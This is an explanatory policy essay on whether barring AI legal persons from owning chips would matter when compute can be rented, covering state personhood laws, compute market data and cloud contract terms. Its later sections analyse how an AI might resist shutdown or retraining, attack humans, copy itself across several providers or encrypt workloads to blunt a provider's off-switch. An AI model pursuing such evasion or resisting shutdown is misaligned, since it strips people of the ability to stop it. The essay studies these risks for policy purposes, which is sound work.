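# Renting cloud compute as a substitute for owning chips under an AI ownership ban

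## What would an AI ownership ban forbid?

An AI ownership ban would stop AI systems from owning the computer chips and data centres that AI runs on, even if the law let them own other things. No country has such a rule, and it would have no effect today because no AI system can legally own anything. The idea is part of a debate about what should happen if the law one day treats some AI systems as it treats companies. Someone may be willing to let an AI hold a bank account but not accumulate chips, because AI systems need chips to run, copy themselves or improve themselves. But it is easy to use chips without owning them. Cloud companies rent them out over the internet, and AI companies sell the answers of models that run on them. The usefulness of a ban therefore depends on how much an AI could do by renting chips or buying those answers.

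A company is the standard example of a legal person that is not a human being. It can own a building, sign a contract, sue, and pay a fine in its own name. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations that state law gives to an individual or to "a person other than an individual", a phrase that covers companies. An AI legal person would be an AI system that held rights and duties in the same way. Today's AI systems are property. The company that owns one can change it or delete it, and keeps whatever it earns.

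A company doesn't need to be conscious to have legal status, but the law controls it partly through people. According to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, fines deter companies because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. An AI legal person might have no such people. The commentary argues that a court could still punish an AI with goals of its own by taking away the money and computing power it would need to pursue them.

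### The case for letting AIs own things

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues, on grounds of human safety rather than fairness to AIs, that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. The argument concerns systems at least as capable as humans, with goals that partly conflict with human ones. The company that owns such a system has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a strong incentive to resist.

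They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does (5,000 beats 3,000, and 1,000 beats 0), so both attack and get 1,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not solve it, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

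Small contracts might remove the incentive to attack. Suppose the AI invents a vaccine, humans pay for it in computing time, and the deal, which a court can enforce, is worth 3 points to each side. A successful attack would bring 5,000 points, but it would end the game, whereas the parties can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than an attack would have brought. Property rights support these contracts, because an AI that could not keep what it earned, including money, would have no reason to trade.

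The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the players' patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones). They write that including it would generally only raise the number of trades required, but this is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and a successful attack is again the better choice. Larger or more frequent trades would raise that total. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their final version of the game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

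Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that humans own all the computers. In their example, the AI receives some amount of computing power "to be used as the AI wished". This matters for a ban on owning chips because the AI is buying the use of computing power and need not own any chips.

Chips also affect how long the trade could last, since AIs will keep trading only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even once AIs do every job better, provided that AIs run short of something humans can live without. An AI short of energy would gain by taking it from humans and letting them starve, whereas an AI short of chips might prefer to pay a human to look after its servers and save its own chip time for work it values more. On this reasoning, a rule that kept chips under human ownership might even prolong the trade, because AIs would have to keep dealing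 with the owners.

Salib and Goldstein see the danger that a chip ban is meant to address. An AI with money could buy data and computing power, use them for AI research, and make itself so powerful that it no longer gained anything from cooperation. They answer it with limits on conduct. They would withhold three kinds of right:

- a right to self-improvement, because a sudden jump in an AI's power would upset the balance on which the bargain rests;
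- a right to reproduce, because AIs can copy themselves so easily that they could soon outnumber humans;
- a broad right to privacy, because an AI could develop new abilities behind it, and because rivals who cannot judge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

They also suggest that the law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could require AIs to log what they use computing power for and to hand over copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI become too powerful to govern, because many breaches would cause no immediate harm. None of these rules depends on who owns the chips, so an AI could follow them all while owning a data centre, or break most of them while renting one.

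Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, supports the same policy for a different reason. An AI with savings has something to lose from a revolution. If AIs seized human property, each would have to wonder whether it was next, and there would be little left to buy because others would stop working and investing. Assadi compares humans to Alaskans. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take roughly $1 trillion from Alaskans, but they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Letting AIs keep their wages would also give a company a commercial reason to make its AIs share its aims, because it would need them to choose to pay back their costs. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, assume that AIs will want to buy human labour and treat the degree of conflict between human and AI goals as fixed.

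The argument breaks down if one AI far surpasses all the others, because it would then have no one to coordinate with. In a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway software improvement at 5–10%, arguing in part that the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to sustain it. A chip ban fits this version of the argument less well because it would single out AIs as a class, and Assadi warns that denying AIs rights would give them a common cause against humans. But being unable to own one kind of asset is a much milder grievance than being unable to own any.

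### The states that deny AI personhood

American legislators have mostly gone the opposite way. By AI Frontiers' count, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out AI personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Idaho's legislators mainly wanted to block legal rights for nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. The law took effect on 1 July 2022, according to *Personhood* (2022), an entry on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from receiving personhood, but companies and towns that the state already recognised keep theirs.

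North Dakota reached the same result in 2023 by defining "person" to include organisations but not AI (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *House Bill No. 1361*). Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land or bodies of water. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its wording also excludes algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification* (2025). A Kentucky legislator proposed a similar law in September 2026 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

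These laws change little at present, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from deciding on their own initiative that an AI is a person. But they also amount to a complete ban on AI property, even without mentioning chips, because something that is not a person cannot own a chip or sign a rental contract in its own name. AI Frontiers points out that the laws leave open whether AI agents may run a company. A company is a legal person, so it can buy or rent chips.

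The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would close much of that gap. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company, and deny them the legal capacity for "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". Everything associated with an AI system would count as the property of the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to be able to trace harm to a human. He said in Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that courts should find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

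A ban on "controlling" property could reach rented hardware where a ban on holding title would not, because someone who rents a server decides what runs on it without holding title to it. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, lists owner, controller and title holder as separate things that an AI could not be. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Married to the Wrong Idea* that the word would make the clause cover smart contracts, which are programs that manage digital assets by fixed rules without anyone directing them. That may overstate the clause's reach. It denies AI systems a legal capacity to control property, which is different from making it an offence for a program to move assets. A court would have to decide how much the difference matters.

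Ohio's House Bill 469 may never become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. On 9 November 2026, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state would probably pass no AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline.

### A ban on chips alone

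Under a law like Ohio's, a special rule about chips would be redundant. It matters only where a legislature has given AIs contract and property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, but excluded chips and data centres. No legislature or author appears to have drafted such a ban in detail. The closest suggestions are in the AI Frontiers commentary, which favours specific bans, such as on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, over a blanket ban on AI personhood. It also imagines a judge barring a lawbreaking AI from computing power. Unlike an ownership ban, that penalty would cover every kind of access, but it would apply only to AIs that had broken the law.

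In its simplest form, the ban would only forbid an AI legal person from holding title to AI chips or data centres. Its drafters would still have to distinguish AI chips from the chips in cars and phones. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers shares, because a company that owns a data centre is a separate legal person, and an AI could otherwise buy all of the company's shares without holding title to the data centre. Finally, they would have to decide how to treat long leases, since leasing a chip for its whole working life would be much like owning it.

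### Three ways to obtain compute

An AI would want a chip for its compute, which means either processing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed. A thousand such chips need 100 days to do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In principle 100,000 of them could do it in one day, though in practice splitting work across so many chips wastes some of their time. A buyer who needs a fixed amount of calculation can therefore choose, to some extent, between holding a few chips for a long time and renting many for a short time.

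Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates a model or changes an existing one by repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task. An AI legal person would need inference compute to operate, because it would be a model running on somebody's chips. It would need training compute to make a successor or alter itself.

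There are three ways to get either. The most direct is to own chips, along with a building and a power supply for them. The owner decides what runs on the chips and for how long.

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a compute provider owns the hardware and customers rent it over a network to run software of their choice. An AI legal person with money and the right to make contracts could rent chips this way and, within the terms of the contract, train a model or run a thousand copies of itself on them. The provider would still own the chips and could do some things with them that a customer cannot.

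An AI could also buy a model's output. The seller chooses and runs the model, and the customer sends requests and pays for the answers. The customer has no direct access to the hardware and usually can't see the weights. An AI could not run itself on such a service, but it could delegate much of its work. For example, it could have another company's model write code, search the scientific literature, or plan the training of a new model, which the AI would then train on rented chips.

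The main objection to an ownership ban is that it covers only the first of these arrangements. An AI legal person that could not buy a data centre could spend the same money on renting one, and the ban would not limit how much it rented or what it did there. If the fear is that a rich AI will train a stronger successor, it could train the same successor on rented chips. Defenders of a ban can reply that a cloud provider's power to cut off a customer is a worthwhile safeguard, or that rented compute will in practice be scarcer, more expensive or easier to monitor than compute an AI owned outright. Both replies depend on how the cloud market behaves, and there is some evidence on this, notably from the years when US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

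## How much frontier AI runs on rented hardware?

As far as outsiders can tell, about half of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) runs on rented hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, whereas Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of theirs. A developer can reach the frontier without owning many chips. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer in 2025 and owned hardly any of it.

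### Who uses the chips and who owns them

The best figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 that count research, training and inference together. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip launched in 2022) that would match a chip's peak speed. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The last column below uses Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*.

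| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

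The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of that. Meta's rentals would raise the rented share a little. The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI has to infer this from electricity use, spending and analysts' reports. The true share could be well above or below half.

The rented share has probably risen since. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has signed many rental contracts. SpaceX, which used to keep its chips for its own models, now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI has not yet published figures for the end of 2026.

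Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle hold about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

Frontier developers don't use most of these chips. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The five developers in the table were therefore using at most about 40% of it. Much of the rest is used to select posts and advertisements for Meta's and Google's users, or to serve ordinary cloud customers. An AI legal person seeking to rent chips would be bidding in this wider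 market too.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has made no securities filings, so estimates of its signed contracts rely on its suppliers' filings and on company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by an investor newsletter, puts OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. These are face values spread over many years, and they include some amounts that are maximums rather than commitments. It is unclear from the documents whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of the total.

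The suppliers own the chips and have to finance them. Oracle raised $20 billion in November 2026 and then insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold while it was renting, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

OpenAI also rents buildings. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for a data-centre campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure, more than five times the power of its fleet at the end of 2025. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, will own and run the site. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

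Anthropic's position is easier to describe because it published a prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. By the time it amended the prospectus on 10 November, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute and running as late as 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

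Anthropic's firmest commitments are minimum payments to three cloud companies, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that these payments together average roughly $34 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) finds another $213.8 billion of much less firm commitments, which either side might still get out of or which depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits.

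Anthropic also has a deal with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips involved, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This contract is much easier to leave than the three cloud deals. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). By then Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month.

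In some of Anthropic's other arrangements, ownership is split between little-known companies. One special-purpose company bought Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were finding lenders for the deal in June 2026, and the chips were reportedly going to sites in four states (Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*). TeraWulf is also leasing out about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years.

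Anthropic will still rent compute under its plan to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it as well as supplying it. Under the plan, a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them. It expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. Forlini describes the programme as essentially Anthropic standing up its own data centres. Anthropic will presumably have more say over how these sites work than an ordinary cloud customer does.

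### The developers that own

Google is the clearest case of a developer with its own chips. It owns the largest stock of compute in the world, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it because Google also rents chips to outsiders and runs its search and advertising on them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts compute by the developer that uses it, so a TPU that Anthropic rents from Google is included in Anthropic's total.

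Meta owns a very large fleet too, but it also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips. AIStockWire puts Meta's signed contracts at $65.2 billion, less than a tenth of OpenAI's figure. Outside investors will share ownership of Hyperion, one of Meta's largest planned data centres. Epoch AI still attributes such sites to the technology company because it tries to record who controls the chips. It doesn't apply the strict legal test that a court enforcing an ownership ban would have to use.

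xAI was, before SpaceX bought it, the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used. Even there, other investors had stakes in some of the data centres. Since then SpaceX has become a landlord, and the $3.1 billion a month it expects from Anthropic is a good measure of how far that has gone.

The evidence on Chinese laboratories is too poor to show what share of their frontier AI runs on rented chips. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use began with the largest American developers, and its ownership data puts all Chinese companies into one category. Epoch thinks most of the chips these companies own are probably in China, and notes that the companies can also rent capacity abroad. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, runs a large cloud business and so presumably resembles Google more than OpenAI.

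An ownership ban would keep AI legal persons out of frontier development if developers had to own their chips to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic show that they don't, so for judging a ban, these two companies matter more than the average. If the law had forbidden them to own AI chips, they would have had to change very little about how they obtain compute.

An AI legal person might find it much harder to get the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have enormous revenues, and several of their suppliers are also their shareholders. Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more financing if it meets certain conditions.

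### By the hour, by the year or by the site

In the simplest kind of rental, a customer rents one or more chips on demand, pays by the hour and stops when it likes. Some providers also sell "spot" capacity, which is usually cheaper because the provider can take the chip back at short notice. This suits experiments, small training jobs and work that can survive an interruption.

Frontier developers mostly reserve capacity for years at a time. OpenAI's deal with the cloud company TensorWave, for instance, gives it 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Such deals give the provider a predictable income, which helps it borrow money to buy the chips, and give the customer capacity that might not otherwise exist. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon are especially strict, because Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than the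 minimum it promised.

Developers can also rent an entire site. A lease on a campus like the one in Ohio provides the building, power and cooling for decades, but it need not include the chips. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Ohio campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. A tenant subject to an ownership ban could not buy that hardware and would need a second contract with whoever did.

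A five-year lease covers much of a chip's useful life, though perhaps not all of it, since the H100 is four years old and customers are still queuing to rent it. A ban that treated every such lease as ownership would prohibit much of the current business model of frontier AI companies.

### Prices and scarcity

Hourly prices are public but rather inconsistent. On 7 September 2026, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, 22% more than a month before. The newer H200 cost $4.56, and the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, cost $6.75. These figures come from *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026), an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24.

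EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two other prices for the H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals at specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 offers from 34 providers. The rental index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September, well below Ornn's figure from the week before. Either the indexes measure different things or the price moves very quickly. Quick price changes seem to explain some of the gap, since Ornn's own price ranged from the mid-$2 range to above $3 within a month, according to Jeong's article.

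At $2.74 an hour, renting a thousand H100s for 100 days would cost about $6.6 million. Running at full speed throughout, the chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the previous section's example, though in practice they never sustain that speed. A moderately successful company could afford the rental, and an AI legal person with a good income probably could too.

Older chips normally get cheaper when newer ones come out, but the H100 has recently become more expensive because companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips have turned to it. Nebius, another cloud company, raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% on 1 October (Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Big buyers have faced delays too. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving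 later than planned.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what a shortage costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments and reported that this cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. The extra expense helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic still got the capacity. At the mid-October index price, $5 billion would rent about 800,000 H100s for a quarter, so a customer with enough money can get a great deal of compute without waiting years.

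The shortage may have eased for small customers by December. On 3 December, the price-comparison service Unit Price Index listed 82 hourly offers on its *Cloud GPU Rental* page (2026), and 24 of them were at least 20% below their median price over the previous 90 days. The offer with the lowest price per gigabyte of memory was an AMD MI300X at $0.50 an hour. Many of the listings are for graphics cards or for chips in other people's spare machines, so they are weak evidence about the supply of large, tightly connected clusters for frontier training.

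### Renting without a credit history

An AI legal person would start with no credit history, but at first this would hardly matter. A provider that rents out chips by the hour risks very little on a new customer, because it can ask for payment in advance and switch the chips off when the money runs out. An AI with a working means of payment could probably rent a few chips the same day from a provider willing to deal with it. A hundred H100s would cost about $6,600 a day at the October index price, though an advertised price doesn't guarantee that a hundred are available.

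Multi-year contracts are different because the provider often borrows against the customer's promise to pay. Lenders want to know whether the customer will still be paying in ten years, and for the Ohio campus, OpenAI's promise alone was apparently not enough. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion to cover a fall in the site's value. Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee similarly protects the company that leases TPUs to Anthropic.

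A newcomer without such a backer would have to pay a large part of the rent up front, accept short and expensive contracts, or build up a record with smaller contracts first. This would slow down a patient and profitable AI legal person but not stop it. An AI that wanted a frontier-sized cluster quickly would probably need an established company to guarantee its rent. That company would have a strong reason to ask what the cluster was for, since it would be liable for the rent if a court or a provider shut the AI down.

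## What does owning chips give that renting does not?

An owner can decide anything about a chip that no law or contract has settled, whereas a renter gets only the rights the contract grants. The difference is large for an AI legal person renting on a cloud company's standard terms, because the provider can usually end the contract at a month's notice without giving a reason. But a renter with enough bargaining power can negotiate most of the difference away. OpenAI has done so with one of its providers, which still owns the chips but gave up most of its power to interfere with how OpenAI uses them.

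### What an owner decides

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every event. The parties write down some specific rights, and the owner of the asset decides everything else. Grossman and Hart call this the residual rights of control. Suppose a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of copies, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't mention a second print run. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether there will be one.

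The second run will probably go ahead, since both sides can profit from it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, so they can charge more for agreeing. In the model, the parties always reach an efficient deal once the facts are known, whoever owns what. Ownership affects how they split the gain, and the split they expect affects how much each invests beforehand.

An AI legal person could run into the same problem when training a model. Suppose it has rented a thousand chips for 100 days and the training turns out to need 110. If it owned the chips, it could keep training. Because it rents, it has to ask the provider, which may have promised the chips to someone else or may charge a lot for the extra days. The AI could instead save the half-trained model and finish it elsewhere, so the provider's power depends on how easily the AI can find another thousand chips.

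*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as only the right to keep others from using an asset. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. Nobody can write a long-term contract, and there are no other yachts nearby. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. He would get 80, less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn. If the chef owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, split the 240 with the customer alone and get 120, so the training is worthwhile.

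An AI under an ownership ban would hesitate to spend money on anything that paid off only on one provider's machines, such as rewriting its software for Google's TPUs, and would do better to keep its software portable. This is less of a problem because there are many other chips to rent and the parties can write long contracts. Residual control over a chip, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, is worth little if the AI can rent an identical chip tomorrow, but much more in a shortage or if all the providers turn the AI away for the same reason.

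Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* treats residual control rights like any other good, with an efficient allocation that varies from case to case. An ownership ban would override that allocation for one class of buyer. Its supporters would have to show that the safety gain outweighs the lost efficiency, and that gain depends mostly on what providers can do to their tenants.

### What cloud contracts let the provider do

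The standard terms of the big cloud companies leave the provider in control. The June version of the customer agreement from Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2026) lets the company suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity is a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose anyone to legal liability. With 30 days' notice, AWS can raise prices or end the contract for any reason. It can end the contract immediately if a government body asks it to. The agreement also disclaims any warranty of "quiet enjoyment", the legal term for a tenant's right to use a property undisturbed.

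Google Cloud has similar powers. In April 2026, its terms gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy, but allowed immediate suspension if Google thought this necessary to protect its systems or obey the law. Google could look through a customer's applications and data while investigating a possible breach, and could end the contract for its own convenience on 30 days' notice. According to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google added a right in September to terminate immediately for a serious breach that the customer cannot put right.

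Microsoft's terms are gentler on customers, at least in the online subscription agreement it has posted since March 2019. Microsoft may suspend only the smallest necessary part of the service, and it normally has to warn the customer first. It generally can't raise the price during a committed term, though it can change pay-as-you-go prices at any time with notice.

Customers who reserve chips for years sometimes get better terms, and the specialist provider CoreWeave's terms differ greatly between customers. CoreWeave's standard contract, its *Terms of Service* (2022), lets it suspend reserved chips as soon as it discovers a serious violation, and read a customer's information to investigate one. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, made public in 2025, lets it suspend service at its sole discretion only for emergency maintenance, for security, or because a court or government requires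 it. CoreWeave can also cut Meta off for not paying. If Meta commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, CoreWeave can end the contract and sell the servers or set them up for someone else.

In its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, CoreWeave gave up the right to end the contract because OpenAI had used the chips unlawfully or broken the acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy for such misuse is to have OpenAI cover the resulting legal claims. If the contract ends for another reason, CoreWeave generally has to keep the service running for a transition period, whose length is omitted from the public copy. The table compares this contract with Amazon's standard terms, which give the customer much less protection.

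| Decision | AWS, standard terms | CoreWeave, contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the customer off | Immediately, for a breach, a security risk, possible liability or suspected fraud | Only for a legal order, agreed maintenance, unpaid bills or events outside CoreWeave's control |
| Inspect its data | Only to run the service or obey the law | Only to obey the law, with written notice to OpenAI first |
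| Evict it | For any reason, on 30 days' notice | For insolvency or an uncorrected serious breach, but not for misuse |
| Raise the price | On 30 days' notice | Fees follow separate order forms, which are not public |
| Change the machines | Allowed, with 12 months' notice before withdrawing an important function | Like-for-like replacements only, unless OpenAI agrees |
| Pass the contract to a new provider | Without consent, if AWS sells its business or reorganises | With OpenAI's consent, except in cases such as a merger |

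In Grossman and Hart's terms, OpenAI has turned most of the owner's residual rights into specific rights of its own. Under an ownership ban, an AI legal person could do the same if it found a willing provider. A legislature that wanted providers to keep the ability to shut the AI off would therefore have to regulate these clauses as well as chip ownership.

### The case for a human landlord

The best argument for the ban is that it leaves the chips with an owner who can cut the AI off. A provider's staff can enter the building and control the power supply. Even under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave can suspend service when a court or regulator orders it to. The authorities only have to give that order to a company whose human directors have a lot to lose by disobeying. If an AI owned the data centre, the order would go to the AI, which would also decide who had access to the machines.

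A provider can also cut off a customer first and argue about it afterwards. If the customer sues, AWS, for example, normally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in question over the previous 12 months. The power to cut customers off is a meaningful safeguard against an AI that is visibly doing something dangerous, since a frightened provider doesn't have to wait for a court ruling.

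A landlord that depends on one AI's rent may be slow to switch that AI off. If it has borrowed billions against the rent, doing so could bankrupt it. CoreWeave has some protection against this because Meta would owe all the remaining fees if CoreWeave ended their contract over a breach by Meta. But such a promise is worth much less from an AI that needs the chips to earn its income. An AI could also gain some control over the chips by lending its landlord the money to buy them. Grossman and Hart note that a company may need its lenders' permission to sell a machine that serves as collateral.

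An AI could protect itself by renting from several providers at once. If it kept working copies at five of them, and each independently had a 90% chance of noticing a problem and cutting it off within a day, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. One surviving copy might be enough to start again. A government order to all five would work better, but the government would have to know about every account. European law also makes it easier to switch providers. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* lets customers covered by that law leave mid-contract on two months' notice. Portable software, which Hart and Moore's theory would lead us to expect, makes switching easier still.

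Long dedicated leases also weaken the safeguard, because the largest customers can negotiate terms like OpenAI's. A small AI renting a few chips would probably have to accept the standard terms, which let the provider end its service at will. An AI with enough revenue to rent a frontier cluster would be more dangerous, but its provider would probably have fewer legal powers over it.

Encryption makes it harder for the cloud provider to know when to act. AWS suggests that customers encrypt their content to protect it, and some recent chips, including the H100, can shield data from the provider even while processing it. The provider can still see how much power and network traffic the AI uses and turn the machines off. But it would have to rely more on outside warnings, or on guesses about what a pattern of activity means.

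An AI might also manage the cloud company. If humans owned the company's shares, this would satisfy a ban on AI ownership, yet an AI would decide whether to cut off another AI's compute. The two AIs might be rivals, and the manager might enforce the rules more strictly than a person would, but the ban would no longer ensure that a human made the decision. Ohio's proposal to bar AIs from management would stop an AI from formally holding the manager's job, though human managers could still leave most suspensions to software and rarely check them.

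The power to cut off an AI's compute is therefore most reliable when the AI rents from a single human-run provider that can afford to lose its business. A small customer is much more likely to meet these conditions than a rich one, unless the law also limits which rights providers can give up by contract and how many providers an AI can use.

### Would an AI with a landlord keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights favors letting AIs own chips. They think that threatening a powerful AI with penalties would do little if it already expected humans to switch it off. They also doubt that a promise alone to leave it running would help, because humans couldn't credibly commit to keeping it as AIs became more capable. They propose contracts that a court can enforce, but an AI whose cloud provider can cut it off for any reason has little to enforce, and it has less to lose by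 turning on humans.

Suppose that in the game, the AI has a 0.1% chance after every 3-point trade of permanently losing its compute, and with it all later trades. Each trade is then worth 0.1% less in expectation than the one before, so trading is worth only about 3,000 points in total, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the chance of loss is below 0.06%. These figures are no more realistic than the game's original ones, but they show that even a small risk of arbitrary eviction could undo the benefit of a very long series of trades.

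But an off switch also makes an attack less likely to succeed. If the landlord could stop half of all attacks, and a failed attack was worth nothing, attacking would be worth only 2,500 points on average. Peace would again be worth more, even with the 0.1% risk of eviction. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest if a landlord could easily evict an AI that behaved well but couldn't stop one that attacked. An AI that rented from many providers with short notice periods could be in roughly that position with each of them, though losing one provider would then harm it much less.

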